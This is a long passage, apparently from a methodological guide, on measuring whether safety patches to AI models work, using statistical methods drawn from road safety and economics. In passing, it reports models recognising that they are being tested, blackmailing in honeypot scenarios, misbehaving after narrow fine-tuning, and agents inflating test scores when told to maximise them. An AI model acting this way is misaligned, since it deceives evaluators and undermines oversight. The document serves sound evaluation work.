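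A developer can reduce the problem by replaying real traffic, which models rarely recognise as a test. For artificial scenarios, the developer should report how often the model mentions being tested and give separate failure rates for runs where it does and doesn't. Suppose a patched model never fails in 300 runs but mentions testing in 270 of them. The other 30 runs give an upper bound of 3/30, or 10%, on its failure rate when it doesn't mention a test, compared with 1% from all 300 runs. Even the 10% is uncertain, because those 30 runs may have involved easier scenarios, or the model may have recognised the test without saying so.

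### When to expect narrow training to carry over

Training on a small set of cases sometimes changes behaviour far beyond them, for better or worse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes how fine-tuning a model on insecure code or plainly wrong advice makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Training on the advice data in *Teaching Claude Why* improved behaviour beyond the cases it covered. Zheng and colleagues' patched models also became much better at resisting an attack that wasn't in their training.

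The quality of the example answers seems to matter a lot. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer in the advice data to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. When they skipped this step, misbehaviour on the honeypots was 19% instead of about 1%. The advice data was small, but it covered many kinds of dilemma and explained the reasons for each answer.

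In one experiment, training on both documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't written to target blackmail. In a separate experiment, improvements from training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The effect of a patch also depends on what the model learned earlier. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning, and found that the models could end up with different values. A developer who applies last year's patch data to a new model therefore can't assume it will generalise as far as it did before.

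These results suggest that a patch will generalise better if its examples vary in subject and format and give reasons as well as correct actions. A few hundred refusals written to one template are more likely to suppress the behaviour only on familiar prompts. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments on its smaller Claude models, so other developers should treat this as a starting assumption to test.

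Sometimes a developer only wants a narrow fix. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, consider it sensible to train directly against a specific jailbreak. The developer can then test mainly with paraphrases, translations and harmless look-alikes, as long as the published claim is only that this jailbreak has stopped working.

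## Estimate the effect when the old model cannot be re-run

An outside auditor, a regulator or a company's incident team often can't run the old model. The developer may have withdrawn it, or the harm may involve live users, as when someone grows dependent on a chatbot over several months. They may have only counts of reports from before and after the patch.

Suppose a regulator receives 12 reports in March that a model gave dangerous advice about mixing medicines. The developer patches the model at the end of the month, the regulator receives 6 reports in April, and the developer announces a 50% reduction. But the developer chose this category because March had unusually many reports, so some of the fall would probably have happened without the patch. Road engineers and economists have the same problem because they can't re-run last year's traffic or job market.

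### Empirical Bayes estimation

Highway engineers usually treat the junctions that have had the most crashes recently. Crashes at any one junction are rare, so a junction with ordinary long-run risk can have a bad year by chance. When engineers pick the worst sites, they include many of these junctions, where crashes would fall the following year even if nobody changed the road.

Empirical Bayes estimation corrects for this by combining a site's record with the records of similar sites. According to Texas A&M University's *Crash Frequency Models Part 2* (2021), researchers at Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory brought the method to road safety in 1981, and the engineer Ezra Hauer later refined it. In *Before–After Evaluations*, Persaud (2018) says it is still the gold standard for before-and-after studies of roads.

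Hauer (1990), in *Empirical Bayes Approach to the Estimation of "Unsafety"*, starts from the idea that every site has an underlying rate, the average number of accidents it would have if conditions stayed the same for a very long time. Let *E* be the mean of the underlying rates across similar sites and *V* their variance. If a site had *x* accidents, its expected number in another period of the same length, with no treatment, is

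α*E* + (1 − α)*x*, where α = *E* / (*E* + *V*).

If all the sites have the same underlying rate, *V* is 0 and α is 1, so the site's own count doesn't affect the estimate. As the rates become more spread out, α gets closer to 0 and the estimate depends almost entirely on the site's own count.

Suppose that failure categories similar to the one about medicines average 4 reports a month, with a variance of 4 in their underlying rates. Then α is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5, and the expected count for April is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 8. The actual count of 6 is 25% below the expected count, compared with 50% below 12. Like the regression formula given earlier, this formula moves the count towards an average, but the regulator can use it without testing anything twice.

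The regulator does need to estimate *V*, but it can see only counts, not underlying rates. If reports arrive independently at a steady rate, the count for one category follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The variance of the counts across categories is then *V* + *E*, so subtracting the mean count, *E*, leaves *V*. In the example, the counts would have a mean of 4 and a variance of 8, so the estimate of *V* would be 4.

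Hauer does this for about 10,000 quiet urban railway crossings in the United States. In 1980, 9,770 of them had no accidents, 160 had one, eight had two and one had three. The mean is 0.0181 and the variance 0.0199, so *V* is 0.0018. Crossings that had two accidents in one year would therefore average about 0.2 the next. If warning signs with no effect were installed at those crossings between the two years, they would appear to cut accidents by about 90%.

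### How much one category can prove

Hauer also gives the variance of the estimated underlying rate:

α(1 − α)*E* + (1 − α)²*x*.

For the medicines category this is 1 + 3 = 4, so the standard deviation is 2, and the April count adds its own random variation. If the underlying rates follow a Gamma distribution, as the method usually assumes, the regulator would see 6 or fewer reports about 36% of the time even if the patch had no effect. So 25% is the best estimate of the reduction, but the evidence that there was any reduction is weak.

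Hauer also describes a junction in Toronto where cars turning left had collided with oncoming cars five times in three years of morning rush hours. The average for junctions with similar traffic was 0.236, and the formula gives an expected 0.93 for this one, or about 0.31 a year. Traffic then grew, which raised the expected number to 0.40 a year. The junction got a green arrow for left turns and had no such collisions in the next year. A simple before-and-after comparison shows a 100% reduction, but even without the arrow, the chance of a year with no such collisions was about two in three. Hauer wouldn't draw a conclusion from a single junction and recommends pooling many.

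Pooling also works for patches. If ten categories each had the same history as the one about medicines, the regulator would receive 60 reports after the patches, compared with the 80 expected if the patches had no effect. Ineffective patches would produce a total that low only about 3% of the time.

The expected count also needs adjusting for changes in use. In the Toronto example, if people used the model 20% more in April than in March, the expected count for the medicines category rises from 8 to 9.6, so 6 reports is a fall of about 38%. Changes in how easily users can report a problem need a similar adjustment, but they are harder to measure. If the developer moved the report button to a less obvious place in April, the number of reports could halve even if the model had not changed.

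### What re-analyses of speed cameras found

Britain installed thousands of speed cameras between 2001 and 2005, mostly at sites with bad recent collision records. The official evaluation compared collisions after installation with those in a baseline period that often overlapped with the years used to choose the sites. *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010) reviewed that evaluation, including Linda Mountain and Mike Maher's empirical Bayes re-analysis of 216 urban sites.

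| Type of camera and collision | Reduction after allowing for the general trend | Reduction after also allowing for regression to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, all injury collisions | 18.8% | 16.6% |
| Fixed, fatal or serious | 38.9% | 23.5% |
| Mobile, all injury collisions | 26.0% | 19.4% |
| Mobile, fatal or serious | 51.6% | 17.6% |

The correction is much larger for fatal and serious collisions, probably because they are rarer, so chance accounts for more of each site's count. A regulator should expect a larger correction for the most severe AI failures too.

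Allsop found a rough check that doesn't depend on a group of similar sites. Four local camera partnerships had kept figures for the three years before the baseline period. Their sites had 757 serious collisions or casualties in those earlier years and 910 in the baseline years. Since the national numbers were falling, the baseline should have been about 681, so roughly a quarter of it was a temporary excess. The evaluation had found a 34.9% reduction in people killed or seriously injured at mobile urban sites. Lowering the baseline by a quarter reduces this to 13.2%, while applying the empirical Bayes results from the 216 sites reduces it to 9.7%. For fixed urban sites, the same two adjustments reduce 46.8% to 29.1% and 29.8%, respectively.

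The agreement is reassuring, though neither sample was representative. Allsop thinks the empirical Bayes correction was too large because it compared the camera sites with ordinary roads that had similar traffic. Engineers and police had chosen the camera sites partly for their history of speed-related collisions, so their underlying collision rates were probably higher. Allsop judged that the true reduction in deaths and serious injuries was 15% to 30% at mobile urban sites and 35% to 40% at fixed ones. Allsop also quotes another analyst who would happily make the correction if someone could supply "an appropriate mean".

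The size of the correction also varies from place to place. In York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership's *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (2025), statisticians at Newcastle University describe their earlier work on mobile cameras. At 22 sites in North Yorkshire, casualties fell by 28%, of which they credited the cameras with 20%. At 56 sites in the Northumbria police area, casualties fell by 32%, but the cameras' share was only 7%. In a newer analysis of sites in York and North Yorkshire, with five years of data before and after, they estimate a 36% reduction after correction. So an evaluator can't apply one study's correction to another.

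Speed cameras seem to prevent injuries on average, but perhaps not everywhere. RAC Foundation's *Speed camera data* (2019) gives an average fall of 22% in fatal and serious collisions near 551 fixed cameras, but also lists 21 sites where collisions seem to have risen enough to justify an investigation. With that many cameras, some sites will get worse by chance. If engineers now treat those 21 sites, the evaluation of that work will need the same correction.

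### Choosing similar categories and checking the result

Hauer accepts that choosing a comparison group involves judgement. In Ontario in 1984, drivers averaged 0.0606 accidents a year, 22-year-old drivers averaged 0.0840, and 22-year-old male drivers averaged 0.1152. Any of these averages is a legitimate starting point for estimating the risk of a 22-year-old man. More specific groups usually fit better but contain fewer cases.

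The regulator might compare the medicines category with all categories of dangerous advice, which average 4 reports a month, or only with the medical categories. If the medical categories average 8 with the same variance of 4, the expected count for April is 9.3 and the estimated reduction is 36%. If both comparison groups are defensible, the regulator should publish both estimates.

The error is more serious if reports come in clusters, because the counts then don't follow a Poisson distribution. Suppose every failure produces two reports, perhaps because the user and a relative each send one. Chance alone then gives the counts a variance of twice their mean, which is 8 when the mean is 4. That accounts for all the variance in the example, so the categories have no lasting differences and *V* is 0. The expected count for April is therefore 4, and the 6 reports that seemed to show a 25% improvement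 are 50% more than expected. The regulator can detect clustering by checking whether one category's count varies from month to month much more than Poisson counts would, and can reduce it by merging reports of the same failure before counting.

Texas A&M University objects that analysts usually calculate the group average from the same counts they then correct, which uses the data twice. Calculating *E* and *V* from an earlier year avoids this.

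The best way to check the formula is to test it on unpatched categories. The regulator finds ones that had about 12 reports in some earlier month and looks at the month after. If they averaged about 8, the formula is working. If they averaged 5, the formula corrects too little, and the 6 reports after the patch are no evidence of improvement.

### Difference in differences

Such a check could fail if the surge in reports was real but temporary. Perhaps someone posted a trick for getting round the model's rules in February, thousands of people tried it in March, and most had lost interest by April. The underlying rate was high in March, so a method that corrects only for chance in the counts will attribute the rest of the fall to the patch.

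Difference in differences uses a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the treatment. The simplest version is

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before).

An early trial of cameras in West London used this approach on a whole road network. Cameras began operating on 85 kilometres of trunk roads there in October 1992. Over the next three years, Allsop reports, those roads had 226 fewer fatal or serious collisions than expected from the trend on similar roads in the rest of London. Other roads in West London had about 75 more than expected, possibly because some drivers changed route to avoid the cameras. Regression to the mean shouldn't bias these figures, because the network included places that had just had unusually good years as well as bad ones. A regulator can also count reports across every category, which includes failures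 that have moved from one category to another. However, a real improvement in one small category may be too small to see in the total.

If the evaluator looks only at the treated cases, the choice of baseline can determine the estimated effect. Economists learned this from job-training programmes. Smith, in *Three Essays on the Economics of Evaluating Social Programs*, describes "Ashenfelter's dip", the tendency of trainees' average earnings to fall just before they join a programme. People often look for training when work has gone badly, and many of them would have recovered without it. Workers in the comparison group had no such dip, so subtracting their change in earnings leaves the trainees' natural recovery in the estimate and makes the training look more effective than it was.

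The economist Orley Ashenfelter recalled that simple difference-in-differences estimates varied widely depending on which months were counted as "pre-treatment". Ashenfelter concluded that random assignment was the only transparent and credible solution, and argued for it at a conference in 1974, when the idea was very controversial. Random assignment is still the better option for a developer who can randomly choose which users get a patch first.

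### A patch after a spike in reports

The next table shows the dip as a spike in failure reports. The numbers are invented and assume that the patch had no effect. They are monthly averages for a group of categories that a developer patched after a bad month and a group that it left alone.

| | 4 to 6 months before | 2 months before | Last month before | 4 to 6 months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
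| **Patched categories** | 8 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| **Other categories** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The fall in the other categories, from 4 to 3, suggests that reports would have dropped by a quarter anyway, perhaps because fewer people were using the model. A change in use affects large categories by more reports than small ones, so it makes sense to compare ratios rather than subtract:

reduction = 1 − (patched after / patched before) / (others after / others before).

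The estimated reduction is 1 − (6/14)/(3/4), or 43%, with the last month as the baseline, and 20% with the month before. With the earliest period it is zero, which is correct. Subtracting would have given a reduction of one report a month even with the earliest baseline, because a quarter of 8 is more than a quarter of 4.

The method's main assumption is that, without the patch, reports in the patched categories and in the others would have changed in the same proportion. An evaluator with figures from earlier months can test this by pretending that the patch came earlier than it did. Here, reports in the patched categories rose by 40% in the month before the real patch while the others stayed level, so the two groups were already moving apart. An evaluator with only the last month's figures could not have noticed this. The assumption is more credible when the groups have moved together for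 a year, though something could still separate them afterwards.

Using an earlier baseline can also be wrong. If reports had risen to 14 because a new feature brought a lasting increase in risk, the count might have stayed near 14 without the patch, and a baseline of 8 would hide most of the patch's benefit. The evaluator needs to know how quickly such spikes normally fade. The best guide is earlier spikes in categories that nobody patched.

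One compromise is to compare periods at equal distances from the peak, such as the third month before it and the third month after. If spikes rise and fade at the same speed, the temporary excess is about the same in both months and cancels out. The comparison can fail if the developer waits for several bad months before acting, or if spikes rise suddenly and fade slowly, as they may after a news story.

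### Matching on the earlier record

Another approach is to compare the patched categories only with unpatched ones that had a similar spike. A London study described by Allsop used the equivalent method for 77 camera sites, pairing each with an untreated site that had a similar collision history, traffic flow and length. The estimated reductions due to the cameras were 12% for injury collisions and 21% for fatal or serious ones.

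But cases with similar counts may have come to the evaluator's attention for different reasons. Heckman and Smith (1999), in *The Pre-programme Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, used a social experiment to find out what people who chose job training would have earned without it. Changes in whether people were working, looking for work or neither explained participation better than changes in earnings did, so methods that adjusted only for earnings missed important differences between participants and everyone else. Much of the bias disappeared when they also used these work histories to estimate each person's chance of joining and compared people with similar chances.

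A developer may not decide what to patch on report counts alone. It may patch one category because a journalist called about it and leave alone another with the same count. Publicity can raise reports for a few weeks, so reports in the first category may be about to fall faster even without the patch. The evaluator should ask the developer how it decided what to patch, and match categories on those reasons as well as on the counts.

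Researchers disagree about when to adjust for starting values. In the applied health studies that Bouka and colleagues reviewed, 49% adjusted for them, 44% didn't and 7% reported both, and few explained their choice. For a patch, reporting both the adjusted and unadjusted results takes little extra work, and a large gap between them suggests that the conclusion depends on how the spike would have faded without the patch.

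This estimate assumes that the patch doesn't affect the comparison categories, but changing the model's weights may affect them. The estimate will be too low if the patch makes the model more cautious about everything, because reports in those categories will also fall, and too high if the patch moves failures into them. If the patch is rolled out gradually, users who still have the old model are a better comparison group, because their reports cover the same categories in the same weeks. However, people who get updates early may use the model differently.

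### Regression discontinuity

Sometimes a fixed rule decides who gets a treatment. A company might restrict every account with a risk score of 80 or more, for example. An account that scored 79 is then almost the same as one that scored 81, except that it kept its access. Two American psychologists, Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell, introduced a method based on this idea in 1960 to study the effect of academic awards on students. If *Y* is the later outcome and *S* the score, the effect at a cut-off *c* is

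the average of *Y* as *S* approaches *c* from above − the average of *Y* as *S* approaches *c* from below.

Chance raises scores of 79 and 81 by nearly the same amount, so both groups regress by nearly the same amount afterwards, and comparing the groups removes this regression.

Chay, McEwan and Urquiola (2005), in *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions That Use Test Scores*, applied the method to schools in Chile. The government's 900 Schools Program gave resources to schools whose average test scores fell below a cut-off. A school's average depends partly on luck, such as which children are in the tested year, so many schools below the cut-off had just had a bad year and would have recovered without help. The paper showed that conventional estimates counted this recovery as an effect of the programme. When the researchers compared schools close to a cut-off, they found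 that the programme still raised scores, but by much less than people had believed.

An invented example with risk scores shows how far the estimates can differ. The company restricts accounts at a score of 80, and each band below contains the same number of accounts. The last two columns give the average number of harmful requests per account in the month before the decision and the month after.

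| Risk score | Restricted | Month before | Month after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–75 | No | 8 | 4.0 |
| 75–80 | No | 9 | 4.5 |
| 80–85 | Yes | 10 | 4.0 |
| 85–90 | Yes | 11 | 4.5 |

The restricted accounts fell from an average of 10.5 harmful requests to 4.25, a drop of 60%. But the average for unrestricted accounts also halved, falling by 4.25 with no intervention. Using difference in differences, the estimated effect of the restriction is 6.25 − 4.25 = 2 fewer requests per account. This is still an overestimate, because the restricted accounts started with higher counts and would have fallen by more even without the restriction.

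Regression discontinuity uses only the last column. Below the cut-off, harmful requests rise by 0.1 for each point of risk score, and a line through the midpoints of the two bands reaches 4.75 at a score of 80. A line through the two bands above starts at 3.75. The restriction therefore removed one request per account, a 21% reduction. Subtracting the averages of the two middle bands would give only 0.5, because accounts with higher scores tend to make more harmful requests anyway. Evaluators therefore fit a line on each side, then check that narrower or wider bands give a similar answer.

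The method fails if people can control which side of the cut-off they land on. Users who discover the rule may keep their scores at 79, or reviewers may nudge a valued customer below 80. Either would usually leave an unusual number of accounts just under the cut-off. The evaluator should also compare things the restriction can't have affected, such as account age or requests in earlier months. A jump in any of these at 80 means the two groups already differed.

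The company may also make exceptions to its rule. If it restricts 80% of accounts just above the cut-off and 5% of those just below it, the share of restricted accounts differs by only 75 percentage points. The evaluator therefore divides the jump in harmful requests by 0.75 to estimate the effect of the restriction on accounts whose treatment depended on the rule.

Even a sound result applies only near the cut-off. A restriction that prevents one harmful request from an account with a score of 80 might prevent far more from an account with a score of 98, or none if the owner opens a new account the same day. To detect this switching, the company has to count harmful requests by person rather than by account where it can.

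### Why a cut-off can't measure a change to the weights

Regression discontinuity suits treatments that a company applies case by case, such as account restrictions, warnings or human review. It is less suited to a patch, even though many developers train on every answer that scores above a threshold. The evaluator could still run the comparison without the old model, by testing the new model on prompts whose old answers scored just above and just below the threshold.

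However, the patched model answers the prompts on both sides of the threshold, so this comparison has the same flaw as treating held-out flagged cases as an untreated control group. If the patch helps both sides equally, there is no jump at the threshold. A jump shows only the effect of including a case in the training data.

The table matches common situations to the methods in this section. The last row applies when the evaluator has only the two counts from the start of the example.

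| Situation | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One category patched after a bad month, with counts for many similar categories | Empirical Bayes | The answer depends on which categories count as similar, and one category rarely proves much |
| Categories patched after a spike, with many months of earlier counts and unpatched categories | Difference in differences, with several baselines | Nobody knows for certain how fast the spike would have faded |
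| A patch that reaches some users before others | Difference in differences between the groups of users | Early and late users may differ unless the developer chose them at random |
| A patch that may have moved failures elsewhere | Comparison of total reports with a service that didn't change | A small improvement can disappear in the total |
| Accounts restricted above a fixed score | Regression discontinuity | The result applies only near the cut-off and fails if people can adjust their scores |
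| A model trained on every case above a fixed score | Regression discontinuity, only for the effect of including a case | It can't measure the total effect of the patch |
| One count before, one count after and no other data | None | The evaluator can report the counts but can't attribute the change to the patch |

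## Keep results honest over repeated rounds and report them

Developers rarely stop after one patch. Suppose the developer in the running example goes through the cycle three times, with a new random sample of 10,000 prompts each time, and every patch cuts all failure rates by 30%.

| Round | Failure rate before the patch | Flagged prompts | Unsafe on re-test | Reported reduction | True reduction |
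|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 200 | 26 | 87% | 30% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 140 | 13 | 91% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.98% | 98 | 6 | 94% | 30% |

The patches are equally good, but the reported reductions rise because rarer failures are less likely to repeat on a re-test. After three rounds the true failure rate is 0.69%, which is 66% lower than at the start, but compounding the three reported reductions gives a 99.9% drop.

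A null re-run in every round would correct this. But repeating the cycle also causes errors that a null re-run can't correct, because they come from choosing among patches and from reusing the same test.

### Choosing the best of many patches

Suppose a developer trains ten patches that are equally good. Each has a true failure rate of 10% on a set of hard prompts, and the developer tests each on its own sample of 200. The standard error of one score is √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or 2.12 points. The lowest of ten draws from a normal curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the best score will be about

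10% − 1.54 × 2.12% = 6.7%.

(An exact calculation gives 6.9%.) The developer seems to have found a patch with 33% fewer failures than the average candidate, but it is no better than the other nine. With 100 candidates, the best score would be about 5%. Larger tests reduce the overstatement. With 2,000 prompts per patch, the best of ten would score about 9%. Testing every patch on the same 200 prompts also reduces it, because an unusually easy set of prompts then favours all the patches equally. If differences between prompts account for half the variance, the best score would be about 7.7%.

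Economists call this the winner's curse. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes it on Chatbot Arena, which let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the score they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten private variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted variants to the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even from identical ones.

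Usually some candidates really are better than others. Let *τ* be the standard deviation of their true failure rates and *s* the standard error of each score. If both kinds of variation follow normal curves, the share of the winner's apparent advantage that is real is

*τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²).

If the ten patches' true rates vary by 1 point around 10%, this share is 1/(1 + 4.5), or 18%. The best patch will have a measured failure rate of about 6.4%, but its true rate will be about 9.3%. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested a noise model of this kind on small Qwen models. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its own instructions and kept the one that scored best on a small set of questions. On other questions, the chosen version's advantage shrank by about as much as the noise model predicted.

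As with repeated training runs, the developer should test the winner again on fresh prompts and report only the second score. The second test should usually be larger. With 200 fresh prompts, the 95% interval around a 10% failure rate is about 4 percentage points either way, while 2,000 prompts would reduce it to about 1.3. A developer who tests three finalists on the fresh prompts and reports the best has made another selection, and needs to test that model again on new prompts.

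Sometimes a retest isn't possible, for instance when an auditor has only a table of published scores. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, developed a correction for this case. It starts from the fact that the winner's score had to beat the runner-up's. Suppose the winner failed on 6.5% of its prompts and the runner-up on 7.5%. Any score above 7.5% would have lost, so the analyst uses a normal curve cut off at that point. The corrected estimate is the true failure rate *μ* at which a winning score would be equally likely to fall above or below 6.5%:

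Φ((6.5 − *μ*)/*s*) / Φ((7.5 − *μ*)/*s*) = 1/2,

where Φ gives the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a value. With *s* = 2.12, *μ* is 9.0%.

Setting the same ratio to 97.5% and 2.5% gives the 95% interval, which runs from about 3% to 23%. It is this wide because the two scores are close, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) warns that near-ties can even produce infinitely long intervals. Andrews and colleagues therefore also offer a hybrid method, which limits the interval to a cautious range calculated for all the candidates at once. In this example, the hybrid method's upper limit would be at most about 14%. If the winner had been far ahead, the correction would have been close to zero.

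*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that the hybrid method assumes scores are normally distributed, with noise that is known or can be estimated. This is a poor assumption when each patch fails only two or three times. Correcting the winner's score also doesn't show that the best patch won. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that correction reduced the inflation in winning scores on language-model leaderboards, but that nearly tied models remained hard to rank.

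### How a test set wears out

A developer can keep every test prompt out of the training data and still fit the patch to the test. Suppose the first patch does badly on held-out prompts about medicines, so the developer adds medical examples to the second. The developer then leaves some examples out of the third patch because they seemed to lower the held-out score. Each decision is sensible, but some are based on results that are due to chance in those particular prompts.

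In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how much reusing held-out data can inflate measured accuracy. They generated data with 10,000 random variables and labels assigned by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They split the data into training and held-out halves of 10,000 cases each and kept variables that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both halves. A simple classifier built from 500 of these variables scored above 63% on the held-out half. Each variable had only a small accidental correlation with the labels, but combining hundreds of them produced a large one.

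The reusable holdout puts a program called Thresholdout between the developer and the held-out cases. The program compares the training and held-out scores. If they are close, it returns only the training score, so the developer learns almost nothing new about the held-out cases. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

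Suppose the threshold is about 4 percentage points. If a patched model fails on 5% of the training prompts and 7% of the held-out ones, the program reports 5%. If it fails on 5% and 12%, the program reports a rate near 12%, and the developer learns that the improvement hasn't carried over to the held-out prompts. The number of questions the program can answer safely grows exponentially with the number of held-out cases, as long as few of the patches overfit. However, the threshold limits precision, and a 4-point threshold would be useless for measuring a failure rate of 2%.

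*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions. A leaderboard reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the margin is 1 percentage point and the best failure rate so far is 12%, a patched model that fails on 11.6% of prompts is still reported as 12%. One that fails on 10.7% is reported as 11%, because the Ladder also rounds scores. This prevents the developer from using tiny differences that are mostly noise.

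To test the Ladder, Blum and Hardt attacked a leaderboard that scored submissions against 4,000 hidden yes/no labels. They submitted random answers, kept the submissions that did better than chance, and combined them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard, the combined answers seemed much better than guessing, but on other data they weren't. The Ladder kept this gap small. It also hardly changed the rankings when Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 submissions from a real competition.

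The Ladder protects less well when a test reports many scores, and safety tests usually report one for each type of harm. A patch can then set a new record in one category or under one weighting of the categories, and each record reveals more about the hidden prompts. Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the test size needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a limit. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks. In 95% of trials with feedback on separate tasks, the attacker's entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. With a single overall score, this happened in 49% of trials.

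Those attacks used thousands of submissions designed to exploit the feedback, and Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

### What fresh test sets have shown

Evidence from ordinary use is more reassuring. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet test. But the newest models lost the least, and the models' ranking hardly changed. If fitting to the old tests had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had the most feedback to learn from. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs et al. compared public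 and final rankings in more than 100 competitions and also found little evidence of serious overfitting.

Most of the ImageNet drop turned out to be regression to the mean. Recht and colleagues tried to make the new images as easy to recognise as the old ones by matching the share of people who agreed with each image's label, but they had only about ten people's judgements per image. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compare this to matching fair coins with two-headed ones by flipping each coin ten times. A few fair coins will land heads every time and seem to match, but they won't keep landing heads. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 people about each image, agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

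A developer who replaces a worn-out set of hard prompts can make the same mistake. If the new prompts come from ordinary traffic and match the old ones on a noisy measure of difficulty, they will tend to be easier than they look. Comparing the new model's score on the new set with the old model's score on the old set would show an improvement that didn't happen. The developer can avoid this by running both models on the new set.

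In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of reusing a test set. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and chose the training settings that scored best on either the test set or separate data. Choosing on the test set inflated scores on every benchmark, but usually by less than the variation from other sources, such as how they split the data. Rankings barely changed as long as they tuned all the models on the test set.

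A developer who tries several patches on the same test tunes the patched model to that test but not the old model. This inflates only the patched model's score, so all of the inflation counts as improvement. Fregonara and colleagues call this kind of comparison unfair.

AI agents that carry out research could wear out a test much faster than people do. But Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found little overfitting when Claude agents developed models on eight datasets, with up to several hundred attempts on each. The agents did just as well when the only feedback was whether each attempt beat the previous best. That restriction also gives a guarantee. With *n* test cases, at most *T* attempts, and a chance *δ* of being wrong at the *j*th improvement, the reported score is within

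√(ln(2*N*/*δ*) / (2*n*)), where *N* = (*T* − 1 choose *j* − 1),

of the true one. With 5,000 cases and 50 attempts, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. A sharper version for rare failures would still allow an error of more than a point by the seventh, and the patch in the running example changes the failure rate by only 0.6.

The agents behaved differently when Bertran and colleagues let them see the test cases and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the test score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. A developer who reads every failed test answer before designing the next patch is between these two conditions, because they see more than a score but usually don't intend to game the test.

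Test questions can also get into a model's training data by accident. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested models on a new version of GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower than on the original, though the leading models showed little or no drop. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some recent base models can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. A developer who publishes a set of safety prompts should therefore assume that later models have been trained on it.

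The most practical solution for a patch is to keep three sets of prompts. The developer can use the first as often as necessary while building patches, the second to choose among them, and the third once, for the published figure. After that, the third set can join the first, and the developer can replace it with new prompts from ordinary traffic, which users supply every day.

### Training on the kind of task in the test

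Even a new test can favour a model whose training resembled the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 language models. With the same training compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each kind of task, such as multiple-choice questions from other tests. The difference between newer and older models shrank to about half a point and was no longer statistically significant.

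Memorised test questions probably weren't the main cause. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear advantage in the usual format, in which the evaluator checks which answer the model gives the highest probability. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models scored higher than the older ones.

Safety patches can have the same effect. If the training examples and the test are all short chat requests, part of the gain may depend on the format. Giving two companies' models the same extra training on related safety examples would make it fairer to compare them. But it would be the wrong way to decide on a release, because users get the model without the extra training. Tests in other formats are more useful for that decision.

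### Failures nobody has seen yet

A patch can only target failures that someone has found. Suppose reviewers sort the 200 failures in the running example by type, such as false claims to be a pharmacist or requests hidden in a translation task, and 60 of them are the only example of their type. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses these single examples to estimate how much is still missing:

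share of failures that belong to unseen types ≈ types seen once / failures observed = 60/200 = 30%.

To see why it works, let *π<sub>i</sub>* be the share of all failures that belong to type *i*. The next failure is of an unseen type with probability Σ *π<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *π<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup>, since type *i* must be absent from the first *n* failures and then occur. The expected number of types seen exactly once, divided by *n*, is Σ *π<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *π<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. These two quantities are almost equal when *n* is large.

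So a patch that completely fixed every known type, and did nothing else, would cut the failure rate by about 70%, from 2% to 0.6%. All the remaining failures would be of types nobody had seen. If another 20 types had appeared exactly twice, the 95% interval for the 30% estimate would run from about 21% to 39%.

The estimate depends on how reviewers define a type. With very narrow definitions, every failure is unique and the unseen share is 100%, so a type should be something that one fix could plausibly cover. The failures also have to come from a random sample of traffic, which rules out red-team findings. Ten attempts by one user don't qualify either, because they make a rare type look common. The estimate also leaves out types that the classifier never catches.

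### What reliability engineers do

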